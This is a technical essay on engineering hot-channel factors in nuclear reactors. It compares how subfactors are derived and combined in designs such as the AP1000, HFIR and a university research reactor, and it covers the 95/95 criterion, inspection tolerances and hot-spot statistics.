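Brondel's average subfactor for spacing follows the same reasoning as Woodruff's. Brondel treated the friction factor as constant, which is equivalent to setting α to zero and makes the exponent 3/2. He also assumed that the plates bow in the middle and stay in place at the edges, so the average narrowing is two-thirds of the narrowing at the centre.

The local subfactor for spacing accounts for a place where the channel is too wide, because water slows down there and cools the surface less well. Brondel assumed that the same channel could be at the narrow limit on average, which reduces its total flow, and at the wide limit at the hot spot. He called this approach very conservative.

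An 8 percent error in cladding thickness changes the heat flow by only half a percent. More heat leaves through the side of a plate with thinner cladding, but the effect is small because the water film's thermal resistance is more than ten times that of the cladding.

The 4 percent allowance for flow covers instrument error, experimental error and the rounding of orifice diameters. Tests on a flow rig gave the diameter each fuel element needed, but the workshop drilled to the nearest 1/64 inch.

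More than half of the local increase comes from the last cause, the rise in neutron flux towards the edges of a plate beside a water gap. Even a plate that matched its drawing exactly would run hotter there. Under the AP1000 definitions, this effect would be part of the nuclear peaking factor. In experiments at very low power, the flux at the edge of the meat was 28 percent above the average across the plate. Brondel reduced this to 25 percent because some of the heat at the edge escapes sideways into the plate's frame. Without the flux rise, the local product would be 1.18, so comparing the engineering factors of two reactors is misleading unless the factors cover the same causes.

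Measured deviations are better evidence than guesses about what a factory might produce. However, the next batch could exceed the largest deviation found so far, and Brondel did not give a probability for any of his values.

### Sampled pellets in the AP1000

Westinghouse used an engineering heat flux factor of 1.03 for the AP1000. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, this factor statistically combines the effects of enrichment, pellet density, pellet diameter, burnable absorber content, rod surface area and off-centre pellets. It is not comparable with Brondel's 1.474, which is a product of maximum values and includes a nuclear peak.

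Westinghouse has no separate engineering multiplier for the enthalpy rise. The DNBR limit accounts statistically for random variations in pellet diameter, density and enrichment, using uncertainties from samples of manufacturing data. The VIPRE-01 calculation of the hot channel includes flow effects directly. Analysts reduce the flow into the hottest assembly by 5 percent to allow for uneven distribution at the inlet, and the program calculates how boiling increases flow resistance and diverts water to other channels.

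Woodruff's formula would not suit the AP1000's open channels, because it assumes that water entering a narrow channel stays there. Mixing between channels is another uncertain input. Tests on 17 × 17 assemblies with grids 26 inches apart gave an average mixing coefficient of 0.059, and the closer grids in the AP1000's upper spans should increase it. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* uses only 0.038. Assuming less mixing makes the calculated hot channel hotter, which adds an allowance not included in any hot-channel factor.

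### Twenty-six factors in the High Flux Isotope Reactor

The heat transfer program for the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR), a research reactor at Oak Ridge, uses an unusually large number of uncertainty factors: 26, labeled U1 to U26. Popov and Hizoum (2024), in *High Flux Isotope Reactor Uncertainty Factors*, reviewed them in preparation for a change from highly enriched to low-enriched fuel. They began by assuming that the existing approach is too conservative and restricts the reactor's performance.

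They sorted the factors into three categories, while noting that the distinction between them is not always clear.

- **Manufacture and geometry (16 factors).** These cover uranium content, fuel that extends beyond its intended boundary, and places where cladding has failed to bond to the meat. They also cover changes in the plates' shape during operation, such as thermal expansion and swelling under radiation.
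- **Operating conditions (3 factors).** These are the reactor's total power, the distribution of power and the temperature of the incoming water.
- **Correlations (7 factors).** These allow for errors in formulas for friction, heat transfer, boiling, the growth of oxide on the plates, and the bending of plates under differences in pressure or temperature.

The factors multiply different kinds of quantities. Some are below 1 because they apply to quantities for which low values are dangerous, including 0.90 for the heat transfer coefficient and 0.80 for the heat flux at which a vapour film covers the plate. The factor for thermal expansion is 2, but it doubles only a small calculated increase in plate thickness.

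The factor for uranium content changes with height. The specification allows the uranium content of a short section of plate to differ from nominal by up to 12 percent. For a "hot" plate, the analysis assumes 0.90 times the nominal concentration in the upper half and 1.12 times in the lower half. Water flows downwards in HFIR, so this puts the extra uranium where the coolant is hottest and its pressure lowest.

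Dividing the uncertainty so finely makes it easier to find the reason for each value, but it also risks counting one deviation twice. Popov and Hizoum identified several HFIR factors that may overlap. For example, some allow for extra uranium across a plate and others for extra uranium at a spot, and the program can apply both to the same place. Woodruff found a similar overlap in his own list. Thick meat appears as dense fuel in X-ray inspection, so the density subfactor may already include some of the variation covered by the thickness subfactor.

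### Data, specifications and judgement

Woodruff found that safety documents for research reactors used a wide variety of factors, often with little justification. The values below show how much the bases for these factors can differ.

| Group | Cause and reactor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Meat thickness, APPR-1 (local) | 1.065 | Largest deviation observed |
| Manufacture | Pellets and rods, AP1000 | 1.03 | Statistical combination of fabrication variations |
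| Manufacture | Total uranium in a plate, HFIR | 1.01 | Tolerance in the specification |
| Operation | Orifice flow, APPR-1 (average) | 1.042 | Flow tests and machining convention |
| Operation | Power measurement, Worcester | 1.05 | Assumption, in the absence of data |
| Operation | Coolant flow, Worcester | 1.10 | Assumption, in the absence of data |
| Correlation | Heat transfer coefficient, HFIR | 0.90 | Assessment of the correlation, accurate within 10% |
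| Correlation | Heat transfer coefficient, Worcester | 1.20 | Scatter of about 20% in published data |
| Correlation | Friction, HFIR | 1.05 | No recorded derivation |

The specification values are limits rather than measurements. They hold if inspectors reject every piece outside tolerance and measure the property that matters. Woodruff doubted the second condition for local fuel density, to which he gave a subfactor of 1.20, because an X-ray reading averages over a small spot and does not show how the uranium is arranged within that spot.

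HFIR's friction factor has the weakest basis of the nine. A 1967 report set it at 1.05 without explanation, and Popov and Hizoum could only suggest that it came from a comparison with a standard friction chart. Measurements in separate experiments on thin rectangular channels agreed with the standard chart only to within 15 percent. The factor's 5 percent allowance is smaller than that margin, but this does not prove the reactor unsafe, since other factors may be larger than necessary.

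Nine of the 26 HFIR factors are 1.0 and therefore add no margin. The factors for total power and inlet temperature are 1.0 because the safety limits already account for those uncertainties. Three of the correlations have factors of 1.0 because the original analysts considered them conservative enough. The factor for plate swelling under radiation is also 1.0, but only because the analysts had too little experimental data to determine the uncertainty. Popov and Hizoum call for new swelling data before the reactor changes fuel.

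Vilim was unusually open about where he relied on his own judgement. He chose several values this way, including the "somewhat arbitrary" 1 percent for the missing dimension in his reactor model. For the density of the liquid-metal coolant, he traced a correlation back through four references to an uncertainty of 0.8 percent. The original source did not specify the kind of uncertainty, so he assumed it was three standard deviations. If it had been one, the allowance would have been three times as large.

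He borrowed many other values from the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a fast-reactor design with similar fuel assemblies. One was the subfactor of 1.14 on coolant temperature rise for uncertainties in pumps, heat exchangers and control systems. It made the largest random contribution to the calculated cladding temperature, and he used it without trying to show that it was valid for his plant. He adjusted borrowed values where he could, sometimes substantially. For example, the same manufacturing error in flow area gave a subfactor of 1.019 in Clinch River's narrow channels and 1.010 in the wider channels of his reactor. Using the full set of Clinch River subfactors unchanged would have raised the calculated peak cladding temperature from 1,263°F to 1,282°F.

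## Combining the factors

Before calculating a temperature, the designer must decide how to combine the subfactors. A channel might be too narrow, hold fuel that is too rich or receive too little water, but it is unlikely to have all of these faults at their worst. For one small research reactor, assuming that all the errors are at their worst together lowers the predicted power at which boiling begins by about a third, compared with treating most of them as random.

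### Three rules

Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the subfactors that act on one quantity, such as the coolant temperature rise. The multiplicative rule assumes that every deviation takes its worst value at the same place and time:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

The statistical rule treats the deviations as independent random errors, which partly cancel because a channel with rich fuel is as likely to be wide as narrow. It combines them as the root of the sum of their squares:

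F = 1 + √[(f₁ − 1)² + (f₂ − 1)² + … + (fₙ − 1)²].

The mixed rule, which engineers call semistatistical, first sorts the subfactors into biases (b) and random errors (r). The biases multiply, and only the random errors go under the root:

F = (b₁ × b₂ × …) × {1 + √[(r₁ − 1)² + (r₂ − 1)² + …]}.

### From multiplication to the mixed rule

Designers of early light water reactors multiplied the factors together. Rude and Nelson argued against simple multiplication in 1960. The basic objection is that independent deviations are unlikely to all reach their worst values in the same channel. If each of six independent deviations has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching its worst value, the chance that all six do so in the same channel is 1 in 64 million.

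According to Vilim, the multiplicative rule predicted temperatures well above those in the reactors as built, so margins were too large. Engineers then developed the statistical rule and first applied it to the Enrico Fermi reactor, a fast reactor in Michigan that later suffered partial fuel melting for an unrelated reason. This rule proved too optimistic. One fault is that it treats biases as if they could cancel, but the spacer wire around a fast-reactor rod, for example, always makes the cladding beneath it hotter. Westinghouse adopted the mixed rule for the Clinch River reactor. Vilim quotes no measured temperatures to support either judgment, so the size of the two errors is unclear from his account.

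Vilim applied the mixed rule to a small fast reactor. Multiplying in the biases raises the nominal peak cladding temperature from 1,172°F to 1,223°F. The nine random errors are between 2°F and 49°F each at three standard deviations, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 60°F. Vilim wanted a bound at two standard deviations, so he added two-thirds of this, 40°F, and reached 1,263°F. Adding the nine errors directly, also at two standard deviations, would have given 1,308°F.

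If the total error follows a normal distribution, the temperature stays below a two-standard-deviation bound with 97.7 percent probability. Vilim argues that this is roughly true even when the individual errors are not normal, provided there are many of them. The argument works best when no single error dominates, but in his example the subfactor of 1.14 taken from Clinch River accounts for two-thirds of the sum of squares.

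The order in which the effects are combined also changes the result. An over-enriched pellet raises the temperature differences across the coolant, the film and the cladding together. The "horizontal" form, which Vilim prefers, therefore adds up all the effects of one cause before combining the total with those of other causes. The "vertical" form combines the causes separately for each temperature difference and then adds the results. Vilim proved that the vertical form never gives a lower temperature than the horizontal form, and here it gives 1,266°F, only 3°F more.

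A simpler form squares every effect separately and gives the lowest temperature of all. Vilim found no sign that designers had used it and did not know why they hadn't. One good reason to avoid it is that it treats a single pellet's effects on the coolant and the film as independent.

### The Worcester reactor

Woodruff's table for the Worcester Polytechnic Institute reactor has all the data needed to compare the rules. Fq applies to heat flux, Fb to the coolant temperature rise and Fh to the temperature difference between surface and coolant.

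| Cause | Fq | Fb | Fh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of fuel meat | 1.07 | – | – |
| Uranium-235 in the plate | 1.02 | 1.02 | – |
| Uneven distribution of uranium-235 | 1.20 | 1.10 | – |
| Narrow channel | – | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Error in measured power | 1.05 | 1.05 | – |
| Error in computed power density | 1.10 | 1.10 | – |
| Error in measured flow | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Heat transfer coefficient | – | – | 1.20 |
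| **All multiplied** | **1.51** | **1.65** | **1.50** |
| **Woodruff's statistical combination** | **1.24** | **1.24** | **1.41** |

For the coolant, the statistical calculation is

Fb = 1 + √(0.02² + 0.10² + 0.16² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 1 + √0.0585 ≈ 1.24.

For the surface, Woodruff treats the heat transfer coefficient as a bias and keeps its subfactor outside the root:

Fh = 1.20 × [1 + √(0.14² + 0.10²)] ≈ 1.20 × 1.17 ≈ 1.41.

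Although he calls the result statistical, this is the mixed rule. Putting all three errors under the root would give only 1.26.

With no factors applied, the predicted power at the onset of nucleate boiling is 818 kW. Woodruff's statistical combination lowers it to 442 kW, and multiplying all the factors together lowers it to 301 kW. Even the lowest figure is about 30 times the reactor's rated power of 10 kW, so the choice of rule has no practical effect on its safety, though it would matter in a reactor that runs close to its limits.

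The largest error dominates when errors are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 20 percent allowance for uneven uranium accounts for about 70 percent of the sum of squares in Fq. Halving it would reduce Fq from 1.24 to 1.17, whereas removing the 2 percent allowance for total uranium would leave Fq at 1.24. A designer using this rule therefore gains most by studying the largest uncertainty, and an error in estimating it changes Fq by almost the same amount.

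The statistical version still multiplies some factors. The temperature difference across the film depends on Fq × Fh, which is 1.24 × 1.41, or about 1.75. The random errors in the two factors have different causes, so by the same reasoning they would all go under one square root. With the 1.20 still outside the root, the result would be about 1.55. At 200 kW, the factors raise the peak surface temperature by 3.3, 7.4 and 13.1°C when applied one at a time, a total of 23.8°C, but by 27.7°C when applied together.

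Woodruff's result also has no stated probability. Vilim's inputs were standard deviations or estimates of them, whereas Woodruff's are a mixture of manufacturing tolerances, scatter in published data and assumed errors. If each of Woodruff's inputs represented two standard deviations, the combined deviation would too, but the table doesn't show that they do.

### Which errors are random

In *Hot channel factors evaluation for thermalhydraulic analysis of MTR reactors* (2004), Khalil, Abdelrazek and colleagues applied all three rules to ETRR-2, a 22-megawatt research reactor in Egypt with plate fuel. They treated manufacturing tolerances as random because the worst deviations do not all occur at the same place. They treated errors in the correlations as cumulative because a correlation that overestimates heat transfer does so in every channel. They also treated errors in measured power, flow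 and inlet temperature as cumulative because these affect the whole core.

| Rule | Peak cladding temperature | Lowest DNBR | Power at onset of boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factors | 92.2°C | 4.84 | 49.7 MW |
| Statistical | 103.4°C | 4.22 | 38.5 MW |
| Mixed | 113.2°C | 2.96 | 32.8 MW |
| Multiplicative | 118.9°C | 2.69 | 29.7 MW |

The 49.7 MW in the first row is the rated power multiplied by the calculated boiling margin of 2.26.

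The mixed result is much closer to the multiplicative result than to the statistical one because the largest errors are in the cumulative group. These include 20 percent for the heat transfer coefficient, 20 percent for the boiling correlation and 10 percent for the measured flow. Most of the statistical rule's benefit comes from letting such errors cancel, which Khalil and colleagues reject.

Woodruff put the errors in measured power and flow under the square root. Moving them outside, as the Egyptian grouping requires, would raise his coolant factor from 1.24 to about 1.40. Vilim treated the heat transfer coefficient as random, while Woodruff and the Egyptian analysts did not.

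Part of the disagreement is about which population to consider. A flow meter's calibration error may well be random across many reactors, but within one reactor it is the same for every channel, so it does not average out. Vilim followed the Clinch River classification and noticed that it treated some errors that looked like biases as random. He suggested that these errors might rarely occur together. He also warned that a designer using the mixed rule has to justify how each uncertainty is classified, and that the classification may not be clear-cut.

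### Errors that move together

The root of the sum of squares is correct only for independent errors. Four independent errors of 10 percent combine to

√(4 × 0.10²) = 0.20,

or 20 percent. If a common cause makes all four rise and fall together, they add up to 40 percent, and multiplying the four subfactors gives 46 percent. Intermediate cases depend on the correlation ρ between each pair of errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that move in step:

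(combined error)² = sum of sᵢ² + 2 × sum over pairs of ρᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ is the size of the ith error. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the four errors combine to about 32 percent. The gap widens as the list grows. Sixteen independent errors of 10 percent combine to 40 percent, but sixteen that move together add up to 160 percent.

Vilim encountered this problem with equipment outside the core. Faults there affect the fuel only through the temperature and flow rate of the coolant entering the reactor. A Monte Carlo analysis of the Clinch River plant, which repeated the calculation with many randomly chosen inputs, showed that the two were correlated. Vilim therefore extended the method to include their covariance, a measure of how they vary together, and incorporated the result into one subfactor on the coolant temperature rise.

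Correlation between neighbouring pieces of fuel also matters. *A New Approach on Engineering Hot Channel and Hot Spot Statistical Analysis*, a report from FIAT's nuclear energy section in Turin, describes a "spot model" that divides every channel into small regions. For each region, the program drew fuel density, enrichment and dimensions at random, independently of all the other regions. It then calculated temperatures for the whole core and repeated the process with new random cores. The resulting correction factors were generally ten times smaller than those from the conservative method.

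Much of that reduction probably comes from averaging. If a rod contains 400 pellets whose power varies independently by 2 percent, the rod's total power varies by only 2 ÷ √400, or 0.1 percent. However, Vilim points out that factories make pellets in batches, so all the pellets in a rod could have a similar error in their fissile content. The rod's power would then be off by the full 2 percent.

The FIAT calculations also showed a limit of the root-sum-square formula, which assumes that a temperature changes in proportion to each error. For quantities that respond strongly non-linearly, such as the maximum fuel temperature, the most probable value differed from the nominal value. The large reduction in the correction factor was also absent for some of these quantities.

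### The 95/95 criterion

Vilim's 97.7 percent assumes that the designer knows every standard deviation exactly. In practice, engineers estimate the spread from a limited number of tests or calculations, and a small sample can make it look too narrow. The US criterion for pressurized water reactors therefore sets a confidence level as well as a probability. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for the reactor developer NuScale gives the requirement as 95 percent confidence that the hot rod has at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding DNB, both in normal operation and in the faults expected during a plant's life.

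The probability is the share of the rod's possible outcomes that the limit must cover, and a confidence level is attached because the limit is estimated from a sample. If engineers repeated the analysis many times with fresh samples, at least 95 percent of the resulting limits would cover at least 95 percent of the possible outcomes. The criterion applies to the hottest rod, so it does not directly give the chance that some rod in the core fails.

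When the results follow a normal distribution, the limit is

95/95 limit = mean + k × standard deviation.

With unlimited data, k would be 1.645. For a sample of 100 it is about 1.93 and for a sample of 10 about 2.91, so a designer with little data needs a wider margin.

Another method works without assuming a normal distribution. It takes the highest result from a set of random runs as the limit, and statisticians know it by the name of Samuel Wilks. The number of runs follows from a short argument:

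1. Let T be the true temperature that 95 percent of all possible outcomes stay below. Its value is unknown.
2. A single random run falls below T with probability 0.95.
3. All n independent runs fall below T with probability 0.95ⁿ. Only then is the highest run too low to serve as a limit.
4. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05. The smallest whole number that satisfies 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 is 59.

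The confidence is 94.9 percent with 58 runs and 95.2 percent with 59. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, since each run draws all of them at once. This is a great advantage for slow computer codes with dozens of inputs.

The resulting limit varies from one set of runs to the next and is usually higher than necessary. On average, the highest of 59 runs lies above 98.3 percent of outcomes. With 93 runs, an analyst may instead use the second-highest result, which varies less. Fifty-nine runs are enough for an upper limit on one quantity, but a claim about several quantities at once requires more.

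The proof also requires independent random draws from the correct distributions. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) used 59 runs to study peak cladding temperature in a transient, but they selected the inputs by Latin hypercube sampling. This method spreads each input's values evenly across its range, so the runs are not independent and the proof does not apply directly.

### The AP1000's DNBR limit

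Westinghouse uses its Revised Thermal Design Procedure to meet the 95/95 criterion for DNB in the AP1000. The procedure puts the random uncertainties into the DNB limit instead of into each safety calculation. *Westinghouse Thermal Design Procedure* (Sung and Singh, 2018) traces the approved version to 1989.

In the older Standard Thermal Design Procedure, analysts instead set power, temperature, flow and pressure at unfavourable values, calculate the lowest DNBR and compare it with the correlation's own limit plus any penalties. This resembles multiplying every subfactor, because it assumes that all the instrument errors are in the harmful direction at the same time. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse still uses this procedure where the revised one does not apply.

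Under the revised procedure, analysts combine the random uncertainties statistically, which raises the DNBR limit from 1.14 to between 1.21 and 1.25. Safety analyses then use nominal plant conditions, because adding the same uncertainties to the inputs would count them twice.

Westinghouse subtracts instrument bias directly from the DNBR margin instead of combining it with the random errors by the root of the sum of squares. Suppose four random errors could each lower the DNBR by 3 percent. Adding them gives 12 percent, while the root of the sum of squares gives 6 percent. If a sensor bias always lowers the DNBR by another 2 percent, including it under the root would raise the total only from 6 to 6.3 percent, so the bias would have almost no effect. Adding it directly to the 6 percent gives 8 percent.

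Westinghouse similarly treats rod bow as a direct penalty of up to about 2 percent, which it takes from the extra margin in its safety analysis limits. NuScale's method also treats rod bow as a penalty that can only raise the limit, while the other terms can raise or lower it.

### Replacing the formula with random runs

Anderson (1991), in *The Probability Density Function of the Total Departure from Nucleate Boiling Ratio*, noted that analysts already combined DNBR uncertainties both by root-sum-square and by Monte Carlo methods. The second approach gives the shape of the whole distribution instead of only its width. Sung and Singh proposed a Monte Carlo successor to the revised procedure, and the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes how it works:

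1. Draw a combination of power, flow, temperature and pressure at random from the reactor's operating range.
2. Calculate the DNBR with every uncertain input at its expected value, then again with the inputs randomly disturbed, and take the difference.
3. Draw a random DNBR from the scatter of the correlation and add the difference.
4. Repeat many times and find the 95/95 limit of the results. If they pass a test for normality, use the mean plus k standard deviations. If they fail, use Wilks's method.

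This removes the need to assume that the DNBR responds in proportion to each error, but the analyst still has to choose the input distributions. Westinghouse drew operating states from a uniform distribution and told reviewers that this gives a higher DNBR limit than a normal distribution would. The NRC accepted the choice as reasonable but noted that a uniform distribution is not inherently conservative. In the NuScale review, the NRC said it knew of no approach for determining conservative distributions.

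The reviewers also asked how Westinghouse handled runs in which the code failed. Discarding a run because its result is unfavourable would bias the limit, so they wanted objective rules for exclusion. Westinghouse convinced them that the excluded runs had combined conditions in physically unrealistic ways.

NuScale's method raised a more basic question about what "95 percent" means, because its runs varied both the errors and the operating state. Random errors have a probability distribution, so their 95th percentile has a clear meaning. A percentile across operating states is not a probability if the states were chosen to cover a range rather than to reflect how often the reactor is in each one. Combining the two is valid only if the errors have much the same effect in every state. The NRC accepted NuScale's sensitivity study as reasonable evidence of this, although the study did not prove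 it conclusively.

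## How small a hot spot counts, and how many there may be

Every factor so far refers to a hottest point, but fuel is uneven at every scale, down to single grains of uranium compound, so a finer model or measurement will usually reveal a hotter point. A designer can ignore hot spots small enough that their heat spreads out before it does any damage. How small that is depends on the reactor and on which fuel limit the designer is checking.

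### Smoothing by heat and by neutrons

Suppose the uranium in a fuel plate varies in stripes. Some of the heat from a rich stripe flows sideways through the metal into the lean ones. For a thin plate with water on both sides, the heat balance at each position x is

q(x) = 2hθ − kt × d²θ/dx²,

where q is the heat generated per unit area of plate, θ is the plate's temperature above the water, h is the heat transfer coefficient, k is the plate's conductivity and t is its thickness. If q rises and falls as a cosine with a distance λ between peaks, so does θ. The share of the variation that survives in the heat flux to the water is

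1 ÷ [1 + (2πL ÷ λ)²], with L = √(kt ÷ 2h).

L is a smoothing length. The plates of HFIR, the Oak Ridge research reactor, are 1.27 mm thick, and water passes them at about 15 metres per second (Richards, 2017, *Development and Characterization of a Plate Fuel Hotspot Model in COMSOL*). A standard correlation then gives an h of roughly 80,000 W/m²K. With k at 150 W/mK, L is about 1.1 mm. For the small Worcester reactor at 200 kW, Woodruff's results imply an h of only about 680 W/m²K, which makes L about 13 mm.

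| Distance between peaks | Variation surviving in HFIR | Variation surviving at Worcester |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 25% | 0.2% |
| 20 mm | 89% | 6% |
| 100 mm | over 99% | 60% |

These figures are rough because the formula ignores temperature differences through the plate's thickness, but the contrast is still large. Strong cooling makes small defects matter more because the heat enters the water before it can spread.

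Neutrons in a water-cooled core typically travel a few centimetres between birth and absorption, so the neutron flux in a pellet with extra uranium-235 is almost the same as in its neighbours. But the fission rate also depends on the pellet's own uranium, so a pellet with 3 percent more uranium-235 still produces nearly 3 percent more heat. Neutron travel mainly keeps that pellet from raising the power of the fuel around it.

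Hartanto, Chandler and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Fuel Inhomogeneity*, calculated how five uneven uranium patterns in the fuel plates would affect a proposed low-enriched HFIR core. The patterns had peaks 6 to 12 percent above nominal and left the total uranium unchanged. Averaged over 246 cases, the multiplication factor (the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one) fell by 0.18 percent, and the flux of slow neutrons for experiments fell by 0.43 percent. Some individual cases changed more, and one lowered reactivity by about 1.2 percent. These results apply to the core as a whole, not to hot spots, because the calculation used fuel regions about 24 mm tall and left out the small, richer spots that HFIR's specification also allows.

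### Short spikes in the AP1000

In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse takes no DNB penalty for short, relatively low-intensity spikes in heat flux. These spikes come from the same kinds of manufacturing variation that the engineering factor of 1.03 covers. Westinghouse cites one of its own earlier reports as proof.

The DNB calculation itself suggests why a short spike has so little effect. Boiling breaks down in a layer of bubbles that has been building up along the rod, so the heating further upstream matters too. Westinghouse starts from the heat flux that would cause DNB on an evenly heated rod and corrects it with a shape factor, F:

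DNBR = q″(uniform) ÷ [F × q″(local)].

The usual expression for F gives

F × q″(local) = C ÷ (1 − e^(−Cl)) × ∫ q″(z) e^(−C(l − z)) dz,

where the integral runs from the start of the heated length to the point of interest at height l, and C sets how quickly the influence of upstream heating fades. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the heat flux along the rod. The local heat flux therefore has no special status in the DNBR beyond its share of that average.

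If C is 0.1 per inch, a plausible value for a pressurized water reactor, a 3 percent spike over the last half inch raises the average by 3 × (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about 0.15 percent. A 3 percent excess along the whole rod would raise the average by the full 3 percent and also heat the water more.

This reasoning is less secure for severe spikes, and Westinghouse's finding for low-intensity spikes should not be extended to them. The *Bibliographical Review of DNB Data in Non-Uniformly Heated Channels* compared predictions from three older correlations with test data. The shape factor always improved the predictions, but for hot patches and low steam content the remaining errors were generally too large for detailed design.

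The melting limit has no comparable averaging along the rod, because most of a pellet's heat leaves through the cladding beside it. Westinghouse therefore keeps the engineering factor of 1.03 in the linear heat rate. The factor raises the highest local rate in overpower faults from 21.80 to 22.45 kW/ft, against a limit of 22.5. By Westinghouse's conductivity formula, this 3 percent difference changes the pellet's centre temperature by about 100°F, whereas the same spike over half an inch changes the DNBR by a small fraction of a percent. The loss-of-coolant limit is also sensitive to local power.

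### The resolution of an X-ray inspection

Inspectors check how evenly uranium is spread in a fuel plate by passing an X-ray beam through it and calculating the fuel density from the intensity that gets through. The University of Michigan specification that Woodruff used allows the density in a spot 0.08 inches (2 mm) across to differ from the plate's average by up to 20 percent, or up to 30 percent in short regions near the ends.

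Each reading is an average over the spot, so it does not show how the fuel is arranged inside, as Woodruff warned. In an extreme case, a spot at the permitted 1.20 times the average could have all its fuel in one half, where the density would be 2.4 times the average.

A tolerance is therefore meaningless without a spot size. Woodruff notes that a smaller aperture with a larger tolerance, or a larger aperture with a smaller one, could indicate the same homogeneity. If the unevenness came from tiny, independent clumps, the spread of the readings would be inversely proportional to the spot's diameter. A tolerance of 20 percent at 0.08 inches would then be equivalent to 40 percent at 0.04 inches or 10 percent at 0.16 inches. By 1997, the reasons for choosing 0.08 inches and 20 percent seemed "to have been lost over the years".

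The specification also has a rule for a "high" spot, one that exceeds 20 percent. Inspectors take four more readings at the corners of a half-inch square centred on the spot, and the average of all five must be less than 20 percent above the plate's average. Read literally, this rule would allow a spot with almost twice the average density if the four corners were exactly average. Woodruff thought the method seemed to allow for heat flowing from an isolated spot into the leaner fuel around it.

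Whether that credit is justified depends on the reactor. The corners of the square are 9 mm from its centre. The smoothing length at Worcester is about 13 mm, so heat spreads that far, but in HFIR it is about 1.1 mm, so the leaner fuel at the corners would hardly help. Woodruff was also more concerned about low-enriched fuel, which has less aluminium mixed into it and generally conducts heat much less well. He wanted more work on how a density reading relates to the arrangement of the fuel, but did not conclude that the inspections were inadequate for accepting plates.

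### HFIR's segregation factor

HFIR's inspection beam is 5/64 of an inch across, almost the same size. Popov and Hizoum trace the history of the factor for segregation, a local pocket of extra uranium. The original specification allowed 30 percent more fuel than nominal within the beam's width, and analysts set the factor at 1.30. The current specification allows 27 percent more, and the factor is 1.27. Both values come directly from the acceptance limits, so they cover the average over the spot but not any lumping inside it.

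For the planned low-enriched silicide fuel, a 2023 calculation by Hizoum and a colleague gave 1.12. Popov and Hizoum attribute the decrease to the amount of extra silicide that could be packed into a spot of the current inspection size. Less can probably be added because low-enriched fuel needs much more uranium in total, so its particles already fill more of the available space. Because the three numbers have different bases, the drop from 1.27 to 1.12 does not mean that factories have become more precise. The 1.12 is also provisional, because the fuel's specification was not final, and Popov and Hizoum say the factor needs re-evaluation. A smaller inspection spot could well give a higher value.

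HFIR analysts treat a defect as a hot spot only if it is too small to affect anything except the local heat flux or water speed. A segregated pocket easily qualifies, because a 27 percent excess across one beam width adds only about 0.1 percent to the heat that water collects along a 20-inch strip of fuel.

The reactor's heat transfer program applies the segregation factor directly to the heat flux entering the water and ignores sideways heat flow in the plate. This is pessimistic because, by the rough formula above, sideways flow leaves only a quarter of a variation when the rich and lean bands are each about as wide as the beam. Fuel lumped inside the beam would have the opposite effect, and comparing the two effects requires a detailed model.

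Richards built such a model for what he considered the worst defect that can pass inspection, a pocket of extra fuel beneath a patch of unbonded cladding. The pocket produces more heat where the missing bond makes it harder for heat to escape. He varied 18 inputs to find which mattered most, then repeated the work with a different mesh, the grid of small cells on which the program solves its equations. The ranking stayed the same, which is evidence that the mesh was fine enough for ranking the inputs.

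### Counting the spots

The size chosen for a hot spot determines how many a core contains. Suppose 1,000 spots have the same nominal temperature and independent, normally distributed errors, and the temperature limit is two standard deviations above nominal. Each spot has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so on average about 23 spots do, and at least one almost certainly does.

To keep the chance of any exceedance at 5 percent, each spot may have a probability p of only

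p = 1 − 0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00005,

which requires about 3.9 standard deviations.

| Independent spots | Average number above two standard deviations | Margin for a 5% chance of any exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.64 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 228 | 4.41 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of spots. One standard deviation was about 20°F in Vilim's small fast reactor, so raising the margin from 2 to 3.9 standard deviations would add about 38°F. Finding evidence to support the larger margin is harder, because it relies on the shape of the distribution out to about 1 case in 20,000, and few manufacturing records cover cases that rare.

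Most spots in a real core are cooler than the worst one and add much less to the average number above the limit. Lowering the nominal temperature of all 1,000 spots by one standard deviation would reduce that number from 23 to 1.3.

The margin in the table also depends on the spot size the analyst assumes. Dividing each spot into ten turns 1,000 spots into 10,000 and raises the margin from 3.9 to 4.4 standard deviations, although nothing in the core has changed. Amendola (1970) addressed this by defining a hot spot so that the probability of exceeding a critical temperature relates to the size of the zone where it happens. With his method, the hot-channel factors do not depend on the assumed spot size, provided the uncertainties are correctly specified.

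That condition matters because independent pellet errors partly average out, so the standard deviation shrinks as the length of rod grows. Using the same value for every length gives inconsistent factors. Amendola proposed a "specific standard deviation" for errors that vary randomly along the rod. He also distinguished errors that act on single elements, on groups of elements and on the whole core, and applied the method to a sodium-cooled fast reactor design called Na-2.

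### When spots share an error

Errors that act on groups of elements make the spots correlated. In the example with 1,000 spots and a limit two standard deviations above nominal, correlation leaves the average number of exceedances unchanged but alters how they are distributed:

| Correlation between any two spots | Average number above the limit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | almost 100% |
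| 0.5 | 23 | about 65% |
| 1 | 23 | 2.3% |

If the errors are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 spots exceed the limit together in 2.3 percent of cores, and none do in the rest. A designer who wants no hot spots therefore needs a smaller margin if the errors are shared, but a failure then affects many places at once.

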